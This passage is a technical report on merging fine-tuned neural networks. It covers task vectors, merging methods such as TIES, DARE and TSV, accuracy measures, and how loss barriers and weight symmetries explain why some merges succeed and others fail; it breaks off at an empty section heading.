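# Why some fine-tuned neural networks merge well and others do not

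## What model merging is and how success is measured

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their internal numbers, with no further training. For example, merging a network that writes code with one that writes Japanese may produce a single network that does both. The merged network is only as large as one network and takes only as much computation to run. An ensemble instead keeps all the networks, runs each of them on every input and combines their outputs. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream part of language-model development after two years of rapid progress, with ready-made toolkits such as MergeKit.

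Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, merged pairs of image classifiers and kept an average of 98.9% of the separate networks' accuracy. But Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, call merging "highly unpredictable" because some pairs combine almost without loss and others degrade catastrophically.

Merged networks do not seem to perform worse because a single network lacks capacity. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) tested the language model T5-Large on a set of language tasks. Separate networks, one per task, averaged 88.8%. One network trained on the data of all the tasks together reached 88.1%, so a single set of weights can perform nearly as well as the separate networks. The paper's best merge reached 76.9%. People still merge networks because joint training is expensive and needs all the data in one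 place at one time.

In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) describes exponential growth in the number of models on the public repository Hugging Face, and estimates that merging produced roughly 30% of the models on its Open LLM Leaderboard. People still find good combinations mostly by trying them. To improve four text classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues collected 427 compatible models from Hugging Face, tried adding each one and kept whichever did best on held-out data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. A newer approach, evolutionary merging, automates the search: a program proposes settings, tests the merged model and derives new proposals from the best ones. Crisostomi says this usually takes thousands of tests, each a full run over a large dataset, and presents a version that still relies on search but cuts the computation by a factor of up to fifty. Reliably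 predicting which networks will merge well would avoid most of that work.

### Weights, fine-tuning and task vectors

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Most layers multiply a list of numbers by a matrix, and the entries of these matrices are the network's weights. Large language models have billions of weights. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this many times.

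Developers usually train a neural network in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large, general dataset to produce a base model. They then fine-tune the base model by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for one purpose, such as classifying satellite photographs or solving mathematics problems. In this report, an expert is a copy of the base model fine-tuned on one task.

Write $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights, as one long list, and $\theta_i$ for the weights of the expert on task $i$. The task vector of that expert is the difference

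$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0 .$$

The task vector $\tau_i$, also called the update, records how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved each weight. Adding $\tau_i$ to the base weights recovers the expert. Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced the term "task vector", fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no such effect, so the direction of the update contains information specific to the task.

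All this arithmetic works entry by entry, so the networks must have the same architecture. In nearly every study of merging experts, they also come from the same base model. This condition is linked to linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low along the straight line between two networks' weights.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while other methods train only a restricted set. A very popular restricted method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is the update $\Delta W$. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the full matrix. An update stored as these two small matrices is called a LoRA adapter.

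A rank-16 LoRA update can act along only 16 independent directions in a layer that has thousands. In *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots*, Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) observe that methods which merge fully fine-tuned experts well do worse on LoRA experts. They suspect this is because adapters limited to so few directions settle on different ones when trained on different data, and so extract unrelated information from the same input. They also merge the product $BA$ rather than merging $B$ and $A$ separately. Adding the factors separately would give $(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)$, which contains the two wanted updates plus two cross terms, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, that no one trained.

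### The merging methods

**Weight averaging** takes the mean of the experts' weights. For $T$ experts,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i .$$

**Task arithmetic** adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a coefficient $\lambda$, and adds the result to the base weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{T}\tau_i .$$

Task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1/T$ is the same as weight averaging. The only difference is that $\lambda$ can be chosen, normally by testing several values on held-out data. On image tasks with the model ViT-B/32, Yadav and colleagues measured 65.8% accuracy for plain averaging. Task arithmetic reached 70.1% with a tuned coefficient, but only 60.4% with the commonly recommended value of 0.4. Some apparent differences between experts may therefore come from how carefully someone tuned $\lambda$.

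Most later methods aim to reduce interference, the harm that one expert's update does to another expert's task in the merged model.

**TIES** (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") comes from Yadav and colleagues. It keeps only each expert's largest changes, typically the top 20% by size, and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, averages only those with the same sign as the total, scales that average by $\lambda$ and adds it to the base. Suppose three experts changed one weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4. The plain average is about +0.13, which suits none of them. Because the total is positive, TIES discards the third expert's change and averages the other two to get +0.4.

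**DARE** ("drop and rescale"), introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets a random fraction $p$ of each expert's changes to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$, one change in ten remains and becomes ten times larger. This preserves the expected value of every change, and so the expected output of a layer that multiplies by these weights. DARE only prepares the updates for another method, such as task arithmetic, to combine. The hope is that sparse updates will overlap less often. Yu and colleagues could often delete 90% of an expert's changes, and sometimes 99%, without much loss in that expert's own performance.

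TIES and DARE process each weight separately. The remaining two methods treat each layer's update as a matrix and use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. The update is $\Delta = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where the columns of $V$ are the input directions, the columns of $U$ are the output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values.

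**TSV**, or task singular vectors, rests on the finding that a few strong pieces do most of the work. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, kept only 3% of the pieces in each expert's update and lost 1.5% in mean accuracy over 20 tasks. To merge $T$ experts, keep the strongest $1/T$ of the pieces from each and collect them in joint matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$. Directions from different experts may overlap there, so replace $U$ and $V$ by the nearest matrices whose columns all stand at right angles, written $U_\perp$ and $V_\perp$, and rebuild the layer:

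$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \alpha\, U_\perp \Sigma V_\perp^{\top},$$

where $W_0$ is the base model's matrix and $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$. For weights that do not form a matrix, the method falls back on task arithmetic.

**KnOTS**, from Stoica and colleagues, is meant for LoRA adapters. Place the experts' updates for a layer side by side and take one SVD of the whole block:

$$[\Delta W_1, \dots, \Delta W_T] = U\Sigma\,[V_1, \dots, V_T]^{\top}.$$

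Every expert now shares the same output directions and strengths and differs only in its own $V_i$. Stoica and colleagues merge the $V_i$ with an existing method, multiply the result by $U\Sigma$ and add the product to the base matrix. If the existing method is plain addition, the result is the same as adding the original updates, because $U\Sigma$ factors out of the sum. The shared basis matters for methods such as TIES, whose trimming and sign votes depend on the coordinates used to write the update. Stoica and colleagues report improvements of up to 4.3%.

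These are still the standard baselines for newer methods. *ISO* (2026) uses task arithmetic, TIES and TSV among its five baselines, and *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) describes those three and DARE in its account of merging methods.

### Merging for one task and merging for several

People merge for two quite different purposes, and the word "success" changes its meaning between them.

In the one-task case, all the networks are trained on the same task. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best result and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the results instead. They fine-tuned 72 versions of the image model CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best single version had an accuracy of 80.38%, slightly higher than the 79.97% they got by averaging all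 72. They then built a "greedy soup" by starting with the best model, trying the others in order of accuracy, and keeping each one only if the average did not get worse on held-out data. This reached 81.03%. With a much larger model, ViT-G, the same method raised accuracy from 90.78% to 90.94%.

The natural measure here is the gain over the best single model. It is a hard test, and gains are often a fraction of a point. The greedy recipe also has a built-in floor, since by construction it cannot fall below the best model on the held-out data. For pairs, Wortsman and colleagues also report a gentler quantity, the accuracy of the averaged network minus the average of the two accuracies:

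$$\text{Acc}\!\left(\tfrac12\theta_1+\tfrac12\theta_2\right) - \tfrac12\big(\text{Acc}(\theta_1)+\text{Acc}(\theta_2)\big).$$

Whether a merge counts as a success can depend on the baseline. If two networks score 80 and 70, a merged score of 77 is two points above their mean but three points below the better one. It can also depend on the test data. The network made by averaging all 72 models scored lower on ImageNet than the best single model, but on five sets of unusual images it scored 51.45%, compared with 47.83% for that same model.

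When the experts learned different tasks, no one expects the merged network to beat each expert at its own task, though this occasionally happens. The aim is to keep every skill, so success is measured by how much of each expert's performance the merged network retains. A two-point drop would be a failure for a single-task merge (a "soup") but an excellent result for a merge of eight tasks. According to Crisostomi, single-task merging is used mostly in industry, while merging across tasks is by far the more common of the two in the open-source community, where people often have the published experts but not their training data.

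### Normalised accuracy and the share of gain kept

Tasks differ in difficulty, so raw accuracy is hard to average across them. Ilharco and colleagues therefore divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of that task's expert:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{merged}}{\text{expert}} .$$

A value of 1 means that merging did not reduce performance. The 98.9% for pairs is an average of these values. In the same study, the best result from merging the models for all eight image tasks at once was 91.2%. Zhou and colleagues use the same measure for pairs, taking the mean of the two ratios.

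The problem with this scale is that a merge that wiped out everything the experts had learned would not score zero, because it would leave the base model. Gargiulo and colleagues report normalised accuracies of 54% to 72% for the base model, depending on the model size and the set of tasks, so much of the scale on those benchmarks lies below the base model's score.

Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, correct for this by subtracting the base model's accuracy from both numbers. They call the result normalised accuracy improvement. A plainer name is the share of gain kept:

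$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{\text{merged} - \text{base}}{\text{expert} - \text{base}} .$$

A value of 0 means the merged network is no better than the base model, and 1 means it matches the expert. A hypothetical example shows how much the two measures can differ. Both experts reach 99%, but the base model was already good at Task 1 and poor at Task 2.

| | Base | Expert | Merged | Normalised accuracy | Share of gain kept |
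|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 99 | 91 | 0.92 | 11% |
| Task 2 | 30 | 99 | 75 | 0.76 | 65% |

Task 1 merged far better by normalised accuracy. Yet only one of the nine points that fine-tuning had added on Task 1 remained after merging, compared with 45 of the 69 it had added on Task 2. Someone who only wants to use the merged network may reasonably care about the 91 and the 75. The last column is the relevant one for explaining why some updates survive merging and others do not, because the update accounts only for the difference between base and expert.

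The effect is large in real data too. For ViT-B/32 and 20 image tasks, Gargiulo and colleagues report average accuracies of 56.1% for the base model, 91.4% for the experts, 60.5% for task arithmetic and 77.1% for TSV. These averages imply that task arithmetic keeps about 13% of the experts' gain over the base model, although its normalised accuracy is 67%. TSV keeps about 59% of the gain and has a normalised accuracy of 84%. The two methods therefore differ by 17 percentage points in normalised accuracy and by about 46 in the share of gain kept.

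The share of gain kept works best when fine-tuning improved the model a lot, because dividing by a small gain exaggerates small differences. If the base model scores 98, the expert 99 and the merged network 97, the share is −100%, even though the scores differ by at most two points, which might be noise. Any average over tasks can also hide a severe loss on one of them. For example, three tasks at 100% and one at 20% average 80%.

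A merged network's accuracy also depends on which labels it can choose from. In the usual set-up, an image classifier given a digit chooses only among the ten digits, so the task is already identified. Stoica and colleagues added a harder version in which the network must choose among the labels of all eight datasets, without being given the image's source. A network can do well on the first test and poorly on the second, so accuracies from the two are not comparable.

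### The mergeability score

The measures so far describe one particular merge. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, wanted a number for a single update: its mergeability, or how well what it taught the model survives merging in general. Their procedure takes one update, draws $M$ others at random from a large pool, merges them all, and tests the result on the task of the chosen update. After $N$ such trials the score is the average,

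$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the merged model's result on that task in trial $i$. They used KnOTS for most merges, since their updates were LoRA adapters, and found that scores computed with different values of $N$ and $M$ correlate with one another.

The meaning of $S$ depends on $f$, and the study has two versions. In the first, each adapter corrects a single factual error. This version uses only questions that the base model got wrong and the expert got right, and $f$ is 1 if the merged model still answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The base scores 0 and the expert 1 on every question, so $S$ equals the share of gain kept.

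In the second version, each adapter covers a whole language task, and $f$ is the merged model's accuracy. The study includes only tasks on which the expert reached at least 99% accuracy, so $S$ is almost identical to normalised accuracy and does not subtract the base model's accuracy. The two tasks in the table above would score 0.91 and 0.75, which is the wrong order for judging which update survived better. This affects how to interpret the study's main finding, that scores are higher where the base model already performed better.

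Zhou and colleagues also object that a single score per update combines the effects of the update, its partners and the merging method. Averaging over random partners keeps the score from depending on any one draw, but it also hides whether an update merges well with some partners and badly with others. For example, if two updates each score 0.5, one could survive half-intact in every merge while the other survives fully in half of them.

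## Why a shared starting point matters

Averaging two networks produces the network halfway along the straight line between their weights. Training lowers the loss at the two ends, but the loss in between is never measured during training, so the halfway network isn't guaranteed to work. The average is usually worthless if the two networks started from different random weights, but it often works well if they are experts fine-tuned from the same base model. The standard explanation, which Song and Zheng call the key insight behind merging large models, is that such experts tend to stay in a single low-loss region, so the line between them stays there too.

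### The loss barrier

Write $L(\theta)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on some fixed dataset. The loss barrier between two networks is

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the actual loss at a point on the line. The second is the loss that point would have if the loss changed steadily from one end to the other. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when $B$ is about zero. People say that such networks lie in the same basin, picturing the loss as the height of a landscape.

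This formula comes from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021). An older version subtracts the plain mean of the two end losses instead. The two versions agree only when both ends have the same loss. If the loss rises steadily from 0.2 at one end to 0.4 at the other, the formula above gives a barrier of 0 and the older one gives 0.1.

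Earlier researchers had found that a curved path of low loss joins almost any two trained networks. Averaging two networks' weights gives a point on the straight line between them, so the curved path does not guarantee that the average has low loss.

### Sharing the early part of training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "linear mode connectivity" in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They tested how much training two runs must share for the resulting networks to be connected. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with the data in different random orders. Then they measured the error along the straight line between the weights of the finished copies. If it rose less than two percentage points above the mean error of the two copies, they called the network stable at step $k$.

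A very small network for handwritten digits was stable from the first step. ResNet-20, a larger image network, became stable after about 3% of its training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet-50 needed about 20% of its training on ImageNet. So for the larger networks, the two copies had to share an early stretch of training as well as the same random starting weights. Experts fine-tuned from one base model share all of pretraining, which is far more.

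In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet twice on the same new dataset. They also trained two networks on that dataset from random weights. They did this for chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and simple sketches. In general, they found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks, and some points on the straight line between their weights did slightly better than either end. There was a clear barrier between the two networks trained from random weights, even when both began with identical weights.

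The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, compared with 822 for the pair trained from random weights. But distance does not seem to explain the barrier. On chest X-rays, the distances were fairly similar, at 200 for the fine-tuned pair and 255 for the pair trained from random weights, and still only the latter had a barrier.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared the networks' activations using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. On every dataset, the two fine-tuned networks were more alike than the two trained from random weights. On the X-rays, an early block of layers scored 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.009 for the other pair.

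### Why separately trained networks fail to average

A tiny network shows how two good networks can have a useless average. Let $\text{relu}(z)$ be $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and take

$$f(x)=\text{relu}(x)-\text{relu}(-x).$$

This network has two hidden units. The first has input weight 1 and output weight 1, and the second has input weight −1 and output weight −1. Only the first unit is active when $x$ is positive, and only the second is active when $x$ is negative. In both cases $f(x)=x$.

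Swapping the two units doesn't change the network's output for any $x$, because the network adds the same two terms in the other order. But the input weights and the output weights both change from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Averaging the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. At a fraction $t$ of the way from one network to the other, the output is $(1-2t)^2x$. A quarter of the way along, it has fallen to $x/4$.

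The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the units of layer $\ell$, then replacing $W_\ell$ by $PW_\ell$ and $W_{\ell+1}$ by $W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$ leaves the network's function unchanged, provided the layer's biases are reordered the same way. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about $10^{3498}$ such orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50. Randomness in training determines which ordering a network ends up with. Two separately trained networks could therefore learn much the same features but store them in different places, and averaging their weights would mix unrelated units. Experts with a common base don't start with this problem, because each unit is initially the same in all of them.

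Entezari and colleagues averaged pairs of separately trained ResNet-18 networks and measured a barrier of 0.89 on handwritten digits and 0.99 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Both are close to the error rates of random guessing. But separately trained networks do sometimes average well. Networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units had a barrier of only 0.02 on the digits. In their experiments, barriers grew quickly with depth and, in the shallower networks, became small at large widths.

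### Putting the units back in order

If the barrier between two networks comes only from the order of their units, reordering one network to match the other should remove it. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for sufficiently wide networks, most solutions that ordinary training finds would lie in one basin after suitable reordering. They could not search all the orderings, so they tested the idea indirectly. They made several copies of a single trained network, shuffled the units of each at random, and measured the barriers between the copies, which can only come from the ordering. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, these barriers resembled those between separately trained networks. That fits the conjecture, though barriers of similar height could have different causes. Their proof covers only a network with one hidden layer at random initialisation, before training.

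Ainsworth and colleagues then built methods for finding a good ordering. Their fastest one looks for the reordering $\pi$ of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\theta_A\cdot\pi(\theta_B).$$

Finding the exact best matching between the units of two deep networks is computationally intractable. One approximation finds the best matching for one layer at a time while holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. It needs no data and takes from seconds to a few minutes. A second method matches units that respond similarly to the same inputs. A third learns the ordering of units by gradient descent on the loss of the averaged network, which is slower but gives slightly better results.

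All three methods removed the barrier for simple networks on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching gave the first barrier-free line between two separately trained ResNets, but only for networks much wider than the standard ones. On ImageNet the barrier fell by 67%, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that it remained because the networks were too narrow there too. For thin networks, they say they cannot tell whether no good ordering exists or their methods fail to find it. They also constructed, by hand, a case in which no reordering connects two good solutions. The case shows that connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns only solutions that ordinary training finds.

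Removing the barrier between two networks also doesn't guarantee that their average will combine their skills. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on skewed halves of CIFAR-100, each made up mostly of classes that were rare in the other. After matching, the average had a lower test loss than either parent but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than both an ensemble of the two and a single network trained on all the data.

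Merging more than two networks is harder because reorderings that align B with A and C with A need not align B with C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes the weak claim that each pair of networks can be connected after some reordering from stronger claims about many networks at once. The version of Git Re-Basin for many models aligns each network in turn with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average need not lie in any basin, since the networks in it are not yet aligned, and proposes merging networks in pairs and then merging the results.

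### Transformers need more than reordering

Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, have further symmetries. Each layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back. Between these steps, a normalisation rescales the vector by its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so one can rotate the entire stream, build the reverse rotation into the surrounding weights, and get a network with different weights and the same outputs. Attention layers allow more than rotations. Their query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the output.

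In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used all of these symmetries to align separately trained networks. They trained small image transformers (ViTs) and two small GPT-2-style language models, all with six layers. The table gives the loss barriers that remained after each kind of alignment.

| Alignment before averaging | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, books |
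|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in the transformations allowed on the residual stream, so the improvement beyond what reordering achieves comes from rotation. A barrier of 0.41 is still considerable for the language models. It means that the worst network on the line gives each correct next word-piece, on average, only about two-thirds as much probability as its parents do.

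Learning the alignments also takes data and computation, which merging is supposed to avoid. Theus and colleagues train the rotation on the original data to lower the loss of networks near the middle of the line. This can't add any skill to the two parents, because a rotation leaves the function of each unchanged. In every case, both networks had learned the same task from the same dataset. The result supports the idea that much of the barrier comes from how networks store what they learn, but it doesn't yet provide a way to merge a coding expert of one large language model with a Japanese expert of another.

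### Merging across different base models

Merging models that don't share a starting point was still a research problem in 2026. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) finds that merging methods overwhelmingly assume the same initial weights and architecture, and often the same tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that linear connectivity typically fails for the raw weights but often appears once one accounts for symmetries.

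*Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) skips alignment. It adjusts the matrices of language models with billions of weights and substantially different sizes to a common shape, then computes a weighted average without any training. The paper reports that this can be "a surprisingly strong baseline" within the right range of settings, and suggests that failures outside that range may reflect basic incompatibilities that more complex methods could not easily fix.

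A weighted average needs a careful baseline, though, because an average that gives one parent enough weight will perform nearly as well as that parent while containing almost nothing of the other. Theus and colleagues saw something similar when they merged two image transformers, one twice as wide as the other. They found averages with no rise in loss, but only by giving the larger network more weight. The informative comparison for a merge across bases is therefore with the better parent, on a task that only the other parent had learned.

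A more modest aim is to move a single task vector from one base to another, for example when a developer releases a newly pretrained version of a model. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders the task vector to fit the new base before adding it. In its language tests, even the older matching methods used for comparison performed reasonably, with good gains on sentiment classification and recognising duplicate questions. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) instead uses the signs of the new base's gradients to decide which parts of the task vector to keep.

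### When the base model is trained further

Developers often create a new release by continuing to pretrain the old one. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) studied this with the language model RoBERTa in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*. They trained it further on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, then computer science papers, then news, for 12,500 steps each, and kept the model from the end of each stage.

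They first fine-tuned the original RoBERTa on a task and added the resulting update to bases from later in the biomedical stage. As that stage went on, performance fell quickly and then levelled off, well above that of the new base without the update. An old update therefore loses some of its value soon after the base starts to change, but not all of it.

Qin and colleagues then fine-tuned the old and the new base separately on a task about chemicals and proteins, and tested 25 evenly spaced points on the line between the two fine-tuned models. Performance dipped slightly in the middle. The dip hardly changed as further pretraining increased from 2,500 to 12,500 steps. When they replaced the new base with a RoBERTa that they had pretrained from scratch, performance dropped sharply in the middle.

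The type of data mattered more than the amount. The dip was larger for the model saved after the reviews than for the one saved after the news, even though the news model had trained for twice as many extra steps. This may be because news is the closest of the four domains to RoBERTa's original training data, but the experiment used only one order of domains, so it can't settle the question.

Neyshabur and colleagues describe a similar pattern within pretraining. They report that early checkpoints lie outside the basin of the finished base model, and that the network later enters that basin and stays there. Sharing a base therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and two experts from neighbouring releases may be almost as compatible as two from the same release.

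### A shared start is not sufficient

Fine-tuning can also move a network out of its base model's basin. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) produced this effect in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images in a position that indicated the class, and networks trained on these images learned to use its position as a shortcut. They then fine-tuned the networks on images without boxes and looked for a barrier between each network before and after fine-tuning, allowing for reordered units.

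With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to its base, and it kept the shortcut. One such network classified 76% of images correctly when there was no box, but only 24% when a box appeared in a random position. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network no longer relied on the box. A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, if the box had perfectly predicted the class during pretraining. In that case the base had learned nothing useful about the pictures themselves, so fine-tuning had to build a new way of classifying them.

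Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the picture behind it, leave both unaffected. They conjecture that if no symmetry removes the barrier between two networks, the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. They show this for a simplified model with one hidden layer, and their other evidence is experimental. They do not claim the converse, and two networks that rely on different cues can still be connected.

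These barriers lie between a base and its own fine-tuned version. Barriers between two experts fine-tuned from the same base are more relevant to merging, and Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found them in an ordinary setting in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They examined many copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the answer.

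Copies like these tend to perform similarly on standard test data but differently on a diagnostic set. This set contains pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", which share most of their words although the second doesn't follow from the first. Some copies accepted such pairs because of the shared words, and others did not. Juneja and colleagues drew lines among the five best and the five worst copies on this test. Lines within each group were mostly free of barriers, while lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier in the loss on the standard data.

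More training did not bring the groups together. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, copies near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the group that generalised better, but copies deep inside either group moved further into it. So two copies fine-tuned from the same base, with the same data and settings, can still perform badly when averaged. Neyshabur and colleagues did not see this in image networks, and it isn't clear why text classifiers should differ.

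Barriers of this sort account for only some of the failures, because experts can lose a great deal in a merge even when there is no barrier. The studies above mostly measure both networks on one task that both have learned. Suppose instead that expert 1 has a loss of 0.2 on its own task and expert 2, which never learned that task, has a loss of 1.0 on it. If the averaged network has a loss of 0.6, the formula gives a barrier of zero, but half of expert 1's advantage over expert 2 is gone. Work on cross-task linearity examines whether averages of experts on different tasks behave this regularly.

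A shared starting point also cannot explain why some experts fine-tuned from the same base merge better than others, or why TSV kept far more of the gain than task arithmetic when both merged the same experts. Those differences must come from the updates, the choice of which ones to combine, and the merging method.

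## Why adding weight changes can work, and when it stops working

A merged network applies expert B's weight changes to every input, including inputs from task A, which B was not trained on. If the changes are small, we can use calculus to estimate the harm to task A, and the estimate shows which properties of an update should matter.

### From weight changes to outputs

Let $f_A(\theta)$ be the list of outputs that a network with weights $\theta$ produces on some inputs from task A. Its Jacobian, $J_A(\theta)$, is a table with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. To first order, adding B's task vector to expert A has the effect

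$$f_A(\theta_A+\tau_B)\approx f_A(\theta_A)+J_A(\theta_A)\,\tau_B .$$

Suppose a network has one output and two weights, and the rates are 3 and 0. If $\tau_B=(0.1,\,5)$, the output rises by about 0.3. B changed the second weight fifty times as much as the first, but this output doesn't depend on the second weight.

B's update has little effect on task A if $J_A\tau_B$ is close to zero, and large networks have many possible updates that meet this condition. For example, the image model ViT-B/32 has about 88 million weights, while 256 images with ten possible classes give only 2,560 outputs, so many directions in weight space leave all of those outputs unchanged to first order. But training on task B does not specifically select for these directions, because it never uses task A's data.

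### From outputs to loss

Let $d$ be the step from expert A's weights to the merged weights. The loss on task A after the step is approximately

$$L_A(\theta_A+d)\approx L_A(\theta_A)+g_A^{\top}d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H_A\,d .$$

Here $g_A$ is the gradient (slope) of A's loss at the expert's weights. $H_A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Fine-tuning usually ends where the gradient is close to zero, so the middle term is negligible and the curvature term remains.

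If task arithmetic adds both task vectors at full strength ($\lambda=1$), the merged weights are $\theta_A+\tau_B$, so $d=\tau_B$ and the added loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\tau_B^{\top}H_A\,\tau_B .$$

Plain averaging gives $d=\tfrac12(\tau_B-\tau_A)$, and the added loss is

$$\tfrac18\,(\tau_A-\tau_B)^{\top}H_A\,(\tau_A-\tau_B).$$

In a network with two weights and $H_A=\text{diag}(10,\,0.1)$, task A is very sensitive to the first weight and hardly sensitive to the second. Adding $\tau_B=(0,\,2)$ at full strength raises task A's loss by $\tfrac12\times0.1\times2^2=0.2$. Adding $\tau_B=(0.5,\,0)$ raises it by $\tfrac12\times10\times0.5^2=1.25$. The second vector is a quarter as long but raises the loss about six times as much.

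The angle between the two task vectors is also an incomplete guide. At full strength, $\tau_A$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the harm to task A depends on whether B moved weights that task A is sensitive to. Adding the vector (0.5, 0) raises task A's loss by 1.25 whether A's own update was (1, 0), which points the same way, or (0, 1), which is at right angles to it.

Averaging can reverse which of the two vectors harms task A more. Suppose A's own update was (1, 0). Averaging it with (0, 2) raises task A's loss by 1.30, while averaging it with (0.5, 0) raises it by 0.31. Almost all of the 1.30 comes from halving A's own change to the sensitive weight, and (0.5, 0) partly offsets that by moving the same weight in the same direction. An expert can therefore lose skill in a merge because another update interferes with it or because averaging shrinks its own update.

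Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, separates these effects for any coefficients. With two experts and one coefficient $\lambda$, the added loss on task A is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\lambda^2\,\tau_B^{\top}H_A\tau_B\;-\;2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\tau_A^{\top}H_A\tau_B\;+\;(1-\lambda)^2\,\tau_A^{\top}H_A\tau_A\Big].$$

The factor $\lambda^2$ multiplies the interference from B, and $(1-\lambda)^2$ multiplies the dilution of A. The term between them lowers the loss when both updates push A's sensitive weights in the same direction and raises it when they push in opposite directions. If that term is zero, the best coefficient for task A is $a/(a+b)$, where $a=\tau_A^{\top}H_A\tau_A$ and $b=\tau_B^{\top}H_A\tau_B$. For the updates (1, 0) and (0, 2), this is about 0.96. It would be 0.5 if adding B's update raised task A's loss as much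 as removing A's own update. Adding more experts usually increases $b$, which is one reason to expect a smaller coefficient in larger merges.

### When size is a fair guide

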